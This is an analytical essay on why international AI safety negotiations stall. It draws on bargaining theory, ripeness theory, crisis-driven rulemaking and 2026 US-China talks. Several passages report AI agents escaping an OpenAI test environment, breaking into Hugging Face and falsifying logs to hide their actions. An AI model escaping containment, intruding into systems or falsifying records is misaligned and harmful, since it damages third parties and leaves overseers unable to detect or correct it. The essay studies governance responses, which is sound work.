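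In the top row, an immediate agreement would be worth 4 to the two governments together, 3 to one and 1 to the other. If they play the waiting game instead, each can expect only 1, the same as it would have had by conceding on the first day. They can therefore expect to lose half the total value in deciding who gets the larger share.

The same figures can illustrate the other half of Fearon's argument, on enforcement. Suppose the government that conceded gets 1 a year from keeping the deal, could get 5 a year by secretly breaking it, and gets nothing once the other side finds out. Under Fearon's condition for a stable agreement, it will keep the deal if the other side would discover cheating within about 27 months when *r* is 0.1, or within about five months when *r* is 0.5. Impatient governments settle sooner, but they need monitoring that detects cheating much sooner to make the settlement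 last.

Deadlock is not inevitable in this model, because the game also has solutions in which one side gives in immediately because both expect it to. The formula for delay covers only standoffs that begin. A second weakness matters more for AI. The model allows just two possible deals, while negotiators can usually find something in between, such as compulsory reporting for the gravest incidents and voluntary reporting for the rest. Fearon acknowledges this, but replies that making new offers can be difficult for a government that has to get its own agencies and interest groups to agree. He adds that waiting models have tended to match the data on strikes better than models with a smooth series of offers.

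### Faster progress and a larger prize

Rapid progress in AI should make governments less willing to wait. A testing standard loses much of its value if they agree on it after companies have released the models it was meant for. In the waiting game, this means a higher *r* and a shorter delay.

Fearon also considers cooperation that is useful only until a certain date, which may be closer to how some governments think about AI. Suppose two governments believe that a standard will matter only for the next ten years. With *h* at 3 and *l* at 1, and no other loss from delay, each side's concession rate starts at 5 per cent a year. With three years left, it has risen to about 17 per cent, because there is less time to benefit from winning. But a deal made late is harder to enforce, because there is also less time to punish cheating.

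The prize for leading in AI has the opposite effect. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the claim that a country with sole control of powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lasting ability to get its way against every rival. They doubt that this is technically possible, but governments only have to believe it for it to affect the bargaining. If Washington thinks such an advantage is within reach, it will value a standard that protects its lead far more than one that slows its laboratories. Beijing will probably rank the two the other way round, so the gap between *h* and *l* widens for both.

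These effects could cancel out. Raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the expected delay from ten years to two, but if *h* also rises from 3 to 11, the delay is ten years again. The model therefore gives no general reason to expect AI talks to be quicker or slower than talks on trade or arms.

A larger prize also makes promises less believable. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government could feign restraint, wait until it has the advantage and then break its word. To prevent this, the penalty would have to exceed everything the government could gain, and they think damage to its reputation would often be too small a penalty. Rivals also have to worry that future leaders may not share the intentions of those who made the promise.

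If the prize is large enough, a government may prefer no standard to any that the others would accept. The waiting game does not apply to such a government, because there is no such deal it would eventually accept. It is hard to distinguish from a government holding out for better terms, since governments hide their real limits. The difference matters when planning another round of talks, because a government that is merely waiting may give in without changing its mind about AI, while one that prefers no deal will give in only if its interests change.

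Fearon's full model adds the yearly loss to each side from having no agreement. In the ten-year example, if each government lost as much every year without a standard as it would have gained under the less favourable deal, the expected delay would fall to five years. Fearon regards the state that loses less as the more powerful one. That state is also less willing to keep a deal that puts it at a disadvantage, so the only enforceable deals may be those that favour it. If this describes the United States, with its lead in computing power, American power had ruled out many possible standards before any delegate reached Geneva.

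The model is less useful for predicting who will give in, because its account of concessions is hard to believe as a description of diplomacy. In Fearon's equations, the rate at which a government concedes depends on its opponent's costs rather than its own. If other countries raised a holdout's costs of refusing, the standoff would be shorter on average, but only because those other countries would concede faster. This follows because each side must leave the other indifferent between waiting and conceding.

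The example with *h* at 1.5 is easier to connect with the AI summits. Its delay is short because neither side cares much which version wins. Negotiators can shorten a delay in this way by removing whatever the parties disagree on most, and the summits seem to have done this. Governments finished broad declarations on schedule but never produced the thresholds. A text that is easy to agree on for this reason is likely to be shallow, so the waiting game helps explain why states reach the sort of agreements Downs and his co-authors describe.

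### The AI100 panel's findings

AI100 is a programme at Stanford University that recruits a panel of experts every five years to assess how AI is developing and affecting society. Each panel answers the same questions, so readers can compare the reports. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge chaired the panel, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which administers the programme.

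The panel's view of international talks is close to the sceptics'. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's twelve main conclusions, including that AI governance is fragmented and "increasingly framed in terms of national security", with little consensus among states about its direction. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of Japanese coverage, reports that the panel found summits, treaties and declarations emerging piecemeal, and criticised the declarations for having no legal force and no normative effect. The panel also observed that the discussions had shifted from safety to economic benefits, and was pessimistic about the leading countries keeping to any rules.

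The summit declarations have no legal force, though the Council of Europe's treaty will if it takes effect. It is much harder to show that the declarations have no normative effect. The panel would need evidence that the companies that promised risk thresholds in Seoul, and the governments that founded safety institutes, would have done the same without them.

Two other conclusions on Smith's list may help the sceptics more. A small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate the development of the most advanced AI, and investment in AI infrastructure is supporting parts of the US economy. Mint put the expected AI investment of American technology giants in 2026 at about $650 billion and argued that, because so much of the economy depends on the boom, the White House has little desire for rules that might slow it. Delegates at a UN meeting can do very little to change that interest.

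### Preferences fixed in advance

Institutionalists, who think that international law and organisations influence what states do, can reply that the waiting game assumes from the start that talks leave interests unchanged, so it cannot show that they do. In the model, both governments know what each standard is worth to them before they begin, and nothing a delegate says can change that. The model can explain why governments with fixed interests might wait for years, but it is no evidence that real governments have fixed interests. Simmons (1998) recounts in *Compliance with International Agreements* that scholars neglected compliance for decades after the Second World War because realism, which explains world politics mainly through power, dominated the field. The institutionalists' approach gained ground later.

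Fearon accepts that interests change. New ideas or wider scientific agreement can lead governments to see benefits they had missed, and he gives the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as examples. A change of government can have the same effect, and so can new technology, such as the satellites that made it possible to monitor arms treaties. In his account, these developments create a set of deals that both sides prefer to the status quo, and bargaining starts afterwards.

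In practice, it is less clear that interests form before talks begin. Governments often commission scientific assessments through the same international bodies in which they negotiate, so an early round of talks can help create the deals that governments bargain over later. The UN scientific panel on AI could do this by showing governments a shared risk that they had underestimated, though the summits' neglect of the International AI Safety Report is a discouraging precedent.

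Institutions can also help without changing what governments want. Inspections shorten how long cheating goes unnoticed, which makes more agreements enforceable in Fearon's model. Chayes and Chayes likewise argued that the likelihood of discovery deters a government from breaking an agreement, even if no sanctions follow. Fearon also warns that the more firmly governments expect to keep dealing with each other under the same rules, the harder they may bargain over them.

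The summits have produced no clear case of learning that would refute the sceptics, but the sceptics need better evidence too. If they infer a government's interests from the texts it signs, every signature and every refusal will confirm their view. They would need to establish what a government wanted before the talks, from its budgets or its instructions to delegates, and then check whether that changed.

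## The view that a crisis has to come first

Sceptics about talks accept that a government may change its position when events outside the talks change what it wants. On this view, a crisis could have that effect. A government that refuses an AI safety standard in calm times may accept one after a disaster, because refusing has become worse for it than agreeing.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues at length that governments will not move until there is a crisis. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the paper in March. Four months later, a serious AI incident gave governments a reason to reconsider their positions, so readers can compare the argument with what governments did next.

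### Why a shock might work

The paper finds four barriers to global rules on AI. One is the rivalry between the United States and China. Washington can regulate its own companies whenever it likes and has no incentive to restrain them through a treaty. China, according to the paper, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. International institutions are also weak, because they can't force powerful states to comply and they water down their texts to reach consensus.

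Companies also know far more about their systems than any regulator does. Chatham House says Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, less than the big private laboratories spend in a week. The last barrier is that governments no longer share the same facts. If they disagree about what a model can do, they will also disagree about whether someone has broken a rule.

Wilkinson and colleagues don't think better summits or clearer principles can remove these barriers. They think a "focusing event" is more likely to, meaning a rare, highly visible shock that concentrates harm and keeps people's attention. It might be a chain of AI failures that freezes financial markets, or a model that turns out to be under much less human control than its developers assumed. After such a shock, leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block a proposal, and officials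 with emergency powers can bypass the usual objections. The opportunity is short because attention moves on and the old interests regroup.

The paper draws on four earlier crises:

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed | The paper's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked | Governments had a place to negotiate and faced a danger that crossed borders |
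| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital | All major economies suffered at once, and experts understood the causes |
| WannaCry ransomware attack, 2017 | A new British cyber security centre and informal contacts between experts | Reforms in Britain, but few international rules | No international body had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism |
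| COVID-19 pandemic | A weakened World Health Organization | Mostly separate national responses, then an agreement with weak guidance on key points | Governments blamed each other, and the virus's origin and expert advice became political |

The COVID-19 pandemic is the most informative of the four cases because it was the largest disaster but did not produce the strongest rules. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that other factors matter more than the size of a crisis. A crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, people trust the technical experts in the field, and some institution already has procedures for dealing with it.

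This conclusion makes earlier talks look more useful than the crisis view first implies. Governments had negotiated and set up the nuclear agency long before Chernobyl, and the Financial Stability Board replaced an existing forum. The paper credits the WannaCry attack with helping to clarify which targets are off-limits in cyberspace, but it notes that UN experts had developed the relevant norms as early as 2015, two years before the attack. Governments reaffirmed those norms afterwards. Because the paper looks mainly at crises, it can't show how often governments reach agreement without one.

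### Zartman's theory of ripeness

In *Ripeness*, the political scientist I. William Zartman (2000) gives a more precise account of why timing matters, based mainly on wars and the peace talks that ended them. He argues that serious negotiation can begin only when the parties believe they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, where neither can win by escalating and the deadlock is painful for both. They must also see a way out. Each must believe that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is willing to look for it, even if neither has a specific solution in mind.

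El Salvador's civil war is one of his examples. In November 1989, the rebels launched their largest offensive and entered the capital, but failed to start a popular uprising or dislodge the government. The government's supporters learned that the army could neither protect them nor crush the rebels. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, later wrote that the offensive had made a negotiated settlement a serious possibility for the first time.

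A catastrophe can help the parties see that they are stuck, but Zartman does not regard it as necessary, and his theory implies that it is not enough. A government that still expects to win may treat a disaster as a reason to try harder. In *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman (2007) adds that the pressure has to continue after talks begin, while the parties turn a vague way out into a deal that attracts them both. A shock that people forget within months might therefore start talks that never produce a deal.

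The deadlock over AI safety standards is not a hurting stalemate in this sense, because it frustrates the governments that want rules but can leave the holdout comfortable. According to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026, "We're leading now over China by a lot", and promised to keep it that way. A government that believes it is well ahead has little reason to look for a way out of the deadlock.

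The theory's best-known weakness is that people often recognise a ripe moment only after talks have succeeded. Zartman admits that he can't predict when one will occur. Several critics have gone further and accused him of circular reasoning, saying he calls a conflict ripe if negotiations worked and unripe if they failed. He replies that researchers can look for signs of ripeness whether or not talks follow. These include leaders' statements that the conflict has become unbearable, figures on losses, and hints that the other side might reciprocate.

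This answers the logical complaint but not the practical one. Much of Zartman's evidence comes from memoirs by mediators, who wrote them knowing how events had turned out. Judgements made at the time are less reliable. In June 1991, the American secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and told his president that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called this "a crucial misreading".

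### After the breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of September, governments had held several sets of talks and the White House had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies, but the main refusal had not changed.

| Event | Type | Under way before July? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six AI companies, 29 September | New commitment, voluntary | Unclear, but companies had made similar promises in Seoul in 2024 |
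| US–China discussions of an incident channel, which Washington proposed in September | New talks | Unclear, but the idea was already in circulation |
| Security Council session on AI, 23 September | Talks | Yes, the Council had discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| British plan to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 | Future talks | Unclear |
| UN Global Dialogue, first session in July and summary in September | Talks | Yes, under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
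| World AI Cooperation Organization, launched by China in July | New body | Almost certainly, since 29 countries had to agree to join |
| American rejection of global AI governance | Unchanged refusal | Yes |

The Security Council session drew the most attention. A European diplomat said its main purpose was to highlight the practical risks of AI losing control in ways that affect international security, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The Council's September 2025 debate had been largely about military use, peace operations and poorer countries' fear of falling behind, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. The breach may have helped shift the focus, although governments had already named loss of control as a danger at Bletchley in 2023.

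Three company heads addressed the Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate incident reporting. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN scientific panel, wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Amodei then wanted ways for governments to verify each other's promises, followed by a global alert system.

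Clément Delangue of Hugging Face drew a different lesson from the attack on his company, and gave governments different advice from the company whose agents caused it. His team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open Chinese model instead. He told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

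The American position did not change. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Michael Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and urged it to share best practices rather than set up a global regulatory scheme. He had taken the same position there a year earlier. The day after the session, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" Yet his treasury secretary had just proposed the incident channel to China. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended similar back-channels, modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

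Other governments mostly repeated or extended positions they already held. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework, while China asked for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, announced the G20 plan. Norway and Finland called for compulsory testing, but neither was blocking a standard, so their call is not evidence that the breach changed a holdout's position.

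The White House accord is the best candidate for an effect of the breach. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

- Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
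- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the process.

The accord also includes a clause directing companies to prevent their models from hacking or getting into computer systems in unintended ways, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this clause to the companies' disclosures of such incidents. The wording is better evidence than the date that the incidents influenced the accord, since a White House that already preferred voluntary arrangements might have produced some accord anyway.

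However, the accord is a shallow commitment that creates no new legal duties and provides neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the measures could later become law under the document. The accord commits American companies at home, and governments make no promises to each other in it.

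### Was July a crisis?

Supporters of the crisis view can say that the breach was never likely to break the deadlock, because it met only some of the conditions in the Chatham House paper. It involved cyber security, where technical experts have authority, and the basic facts were fairly clear. But it did not hurt the major powers in the same way, and no international body had a procedure ready for it. In those two respects it resembled WannaCry, which led to domestic reforms but very little international law. The breach's early results look similar.

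This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Supporters can call any shock that produces rules a crisis and dismiss any other as too small or the wrong kind. Ripeness theory has the same problem. To avoid it, supporters would have to say beforehand what they expect to see. One prediction that follows fairly directly from Zartman is that no incident will get American leaders to accept a demanding international standard while they say they are winning and can manage the risks at home. If they accepted one without any sign that they felt stuck, the theory would be wrong.

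Less than three months is also a short time to judge the effects of the breach. The first steps were narrow, and a slower change inside the American government would not yet be visible.

### When a crisis makes agreement harder

Pain can make a party more stubborn. Zartman gives the example of the American diplomats Iran held hostage from 1979. The United States expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders took it as proof that the United States had not admitted its wrongs, and therefore as a reason to resist. Pressure also tends to worsen each side's image of the other. If an American model caused a disaster in China, the Chinese government might speed up its own programme rather than trust an American promise. During the pandemic, blame and competition for vaccines overrode a clear common interest in controlling the disease.

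Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that rules written in a hurry can be bad. After the financial crisis, richer countries dominated the bodies that wrote the new rules, and many states hurt by the crash had little influence. Something similar could happen with AI. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford the extensive testing and verification that Altman and Amodei favour. Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. Governments drafting a treaty in the weeks after a disaster would have little time to address this concern.

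The moral objection is that waiting for a crisis means accepting the harm it does. COVID-19 did enormous harm and still brought little lasting agreement. If the crisis involved losing control of a powerful AI system, governments might not get a chance to negotiate afterwards. Waiting is also convenient for a government that doesn't want rules. Zartman notes other scholars' warnings that officials could use ripeness as an excuse for doing nothing.

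### Preparing without waiting

Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they neither want a crisis nor recommend waiting for one. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" to an agreement reached in advance. They advise preparing for a crisis. Governments could agree on red lines that would trigger a response and draft treaties in separate modules, so that they can choose the parts that fit the emergency. For example, draft wording for the ozone treaty's limits on one group of refrigerant gases was ready years before governments adopted the limits in 2016.

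Other preparations don't require a treaty. Governments could give their AI safety institutes formal emergency duties and set up teams of experts who can work across borders. They could also pass emergency powers with clear triggers and judicial limits, and rehearse their decisions in exercises. Companies could build in ways to shut models down. Most of this would be useful even if no crisis came, which is a strong answer to the charge of fatalism. Preparing early also fits Zartman's observation that parties who finally want a settlement usually turn to proposals that have been around for a long time.

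The treaty drafts are the difficult part. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments can leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later, but that a usable draft needs prior agreement on the main obligations and, in general terms, on how to manage compliance and enforcement. The holdouts disagree with everyone else on those subjects. A draft that omits them might barely cover the questions that matter most in a crisis, but including them could reproduce the existing deadlock.

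The paper suggests the UN Global Dialogue as a place for informal work on such texts. Since the Dialogue is not a negotiation, a delegate could discuss wording there without committing her government to it. American officials could also comment on a draft incident-reporting rule without giving up their public opposition to global governance, if their instructions let them take part.

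## The view that Washington and Beijing have to agree first

An AI safety treaty would achieve little if the United States and China both stayed out. Their companies build nearly all of the most advanced models, and the two countries have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Even if Norway, Singapore and a hundred other states required testing, few of the developers they worry about would be headquartered there. Some people therefore think the two governments should first reach an agreement with each other, however modest, and let other countries join later.

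Rivalry is the other reason to start with Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump has warned that regulating AI would help China, and has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A coalition of smaller states cannot answer that worry, because its rules would not bind Chinese companies. A rule that China also accepted would at least address it. Agreement between the two countries would also isolate middle-sized holdouts, which can now refuse alongside the United States.

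The first deal might not need to be ambitious. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the two presidents to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

Even this was hard to arrange. American officials accused China of extracting capabilities from American models, and the Chinese side accused the United States of wanting a monopoly. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

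In May 2024, officials from the Biden administration met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI risks, but they issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The proposal in New York

Neither government promised much before Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. On 7 September, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks. She said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix TV (2026).

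The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American one. The official Chinese account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence about AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

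Bessent gave more detail, saying the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, Roytburg reports. Arab48's report on the incident channel (2026) adds that, before the summit, he named two of the risks they had discussed: AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The US government rejects global rules on AI more firmly than any other, yet it had proposed an international safety measure two days before Trump denounced a "globalist scheme of control" at the UN.

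On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He did not expect the summit to produce any moves towards guardrails, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that both countries had the capability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control, but did not say that he wanted to leave AI as it was.

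The same day, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The New York talks were the first on AI under the trade mechanism, but the Geneva meeting had come two years earlier. Because the new talks fall under this mechanism, officials who negotiate tariffs and export controls are in charge of them.

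Roytburg sees these events as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match. The gap was narrower than the quotations suggest. A promise to warn China about an incident doesn't stop an American company from training or releasing anything, so Trump could accept it and still believe that he was leaving AI as it was. Bessent also described the proposal to reporters, so it wasn't much of a secret. The September record is good evidence that the American refusal did not extend to warnings, but much weaker evidence that the administration would have accepted limits on its companies.

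### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from both.

| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
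| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese passage keeps the ordinary term. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If someone later read the American wording that way, the channel would not cover an attack by the AI agents that companies use today. American officials don't seem to mean this, so the difference is probably about presentation. Still, a shared definition would help the two governments decide during an emergency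 whether the channel covers an event.

Neither version gives a definition. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Arab48 adds that the American document does not name the agencies that will run the channel.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several specialists suggested which incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an obvious trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said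 anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Under Triolo's trigger, officials might be in touch often about break-ins that did little damage, while under Chan's they would not use the channel until someone had been hurt. Frequent contact gives the technical staff practice and makes a warning less alarming when it comes. But each government also regularly learns about weaknesses in the other's companies, which is a reason to share less. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

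A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic systems that require the big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. The White House accord with six companies is voluntary, so it doesn't require this reporting. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, which suggests that even a willing company may be slow to learn of an incident.

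### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, a week before travelling to China with Trump. He said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the ChinaTechNews site. This went further than the September agreement, which mentioned only views on risks and benefits. Norway and Finland want to make testing before release compulsory, but an exchange of practices would not oblige anyone to test.

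China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. In Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he calls in general terms for more cooperation on trade, technology and culture, while Bessent gives the specific plans for testing and warnings. The governments were still setting up the channel more than six weeks after the summit, according to the account of the speech in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

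Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording leaves the scope uncertain. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as first referring to "any military decisions", then saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first wording would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign.

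The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had asked Trump to work with him to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no limits on military systems, and VOA reports that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. The two presidents may well have agreed on what Bessent described, but outsiders have only an American official's summary of it, and the Chinese government has not publicly committed to the military part.

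Even on Bessent's account, it is unclear what the understanding requires. A Centrum.cz article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the understanding, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still be involved, but might do little more than agree. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

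Trump's own announcement was more surprising, because eight weeks earlier he had expected no guardrails at all. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

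It isn't obvious why he changed his language, and the public record is compatible with several explanations. KJZZ mentions a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, so supporters of the crisis view could claim the change as a late success. Voters from both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unchecked data-centre growth. Or he may simply have wanted something to announce after a trip with few concrete results.

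"The two of us" may be the important part of the remark. VOA still reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and guardrails negotiated with Xi alone would not contradict that position. If so, the American objection is partly to the forum, and Washington and Beijing might be able to agree on a subject that is blocked at the UN. Washington has not yet accepted anything from China that it refused from the UN, so this can't be tested until the guardrails have some content.

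### Whether the dialogue has met

Both governments had promised another exchange for November. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had confirmed it for the 27th and that officials were settling the agenda and participants under the trade mechanism. On 24 November, a caption to an opinion article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as upcoming. In the article, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

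Neither government nor the press seems to have published an account of a session on the 27th. The session may have taken place in private, or the two sides may have postponed it. Either way, the dialogue has no published result beyond the September agreement that created it.

The silence is unusual because the two governments publicise much smaller matters. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* reports that a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the commerce ministry described the meeting the next day. The article contains little of substance, but it establishes that the officials met.

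Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had warned a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to make concessions. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Trump and Xi have another chance in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

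### Agreements that need no inspection

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has argued against a deal on the grounds that the two countries lack both trust and the means to verify each other's compliance. Arms negotiators face a similar problem, but they can count missile silos from a satellite, whereas a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. The Chatham House paper also expressed doubt that China could accept inspections that would expose model weights to outsiders.

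How much this matters depends on the measure.

| Measure | What each government would need to check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about incidents | Whether the other side has hidden one | Agreed in September, with no triggers defined |
| Exchange of testing methods | Very little, since each can try a method on its own models | Bessent expects it |
| Human decisions in major military operations | How the other side's commanders reach decisions | An oral understanding, on Bessent's account |
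| Limits on training | The other side's chips, data centres and training runs | Not on the announced agenda |

A calculation shows why warnings and training limits differ so much. Suppose a government that cheats has a probability *p* of being caught by the other side, and that it loses *L* if it is caught and gains *g* if it isn't. Cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *g*, or when *p* is larger than *g* / (*g* + *L*).

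Hiding an incident might save a government some embarrassment. If that gain is worth 1 and the loss from being caught is 4, a detection probability above 20 per cent is enough to deter concealment. Secretly training a model beyond an agreed limit might bring a gain of 20. With the same loss, the other side would need to detect more than 83 per cent of violations to deter cheating. These numbers are invented, but the second gain is certainly much larger than the first if leaders believe that the winner of the race takes everything.

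Incidents are also easier to detect without inspectors. If an American agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, the hospital will notice, and its engineers may trace the attack. The warning is still valuable because it comes sooner and makes the victim less likely to mistake an accident for an act of war. Sacks's objection has little force here, though it has more for near misses inside a laboratory, which would teach the other side a lot but which nobody outside would discover.

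Shared testing methods are easier still. If American researchers described a good way to find out whether a model can deceive its overseers, Chinese researchers could try it themselves and see whether it worked. Neither side would have to trust the other's claims about its models. Trust becomes a problem when governments exchange results, since either side could leave out its worst ones. Some tests for biological or cyber risks are also harder to share, because a detailed method can help someone cause harm.

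Duties before release, Abiri's subject, fall in between. Each government could read the other's law to see whether it requires testing, but without access to the other's companies, it couldn't tell whether they had obeyed.

The Shenzhen understanding doesn't fit Sacks's objection. No satellite can show whether a person or a program chose a target, and neither president is likely to let the other's officers watch. The nuclear understanding of 2024 couldn't be verified either. Yet Xi agreed to the nuclear one with Biden and, on Bessent's account, to the military one with Trump, perhaps because neither government wanted to hand such decisions to machines anyway. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead. A lack of verification therefore prevents agreement only on things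 that one side would like to cheat on, which are the deep commitments that Downs and his co-authors were interested in.

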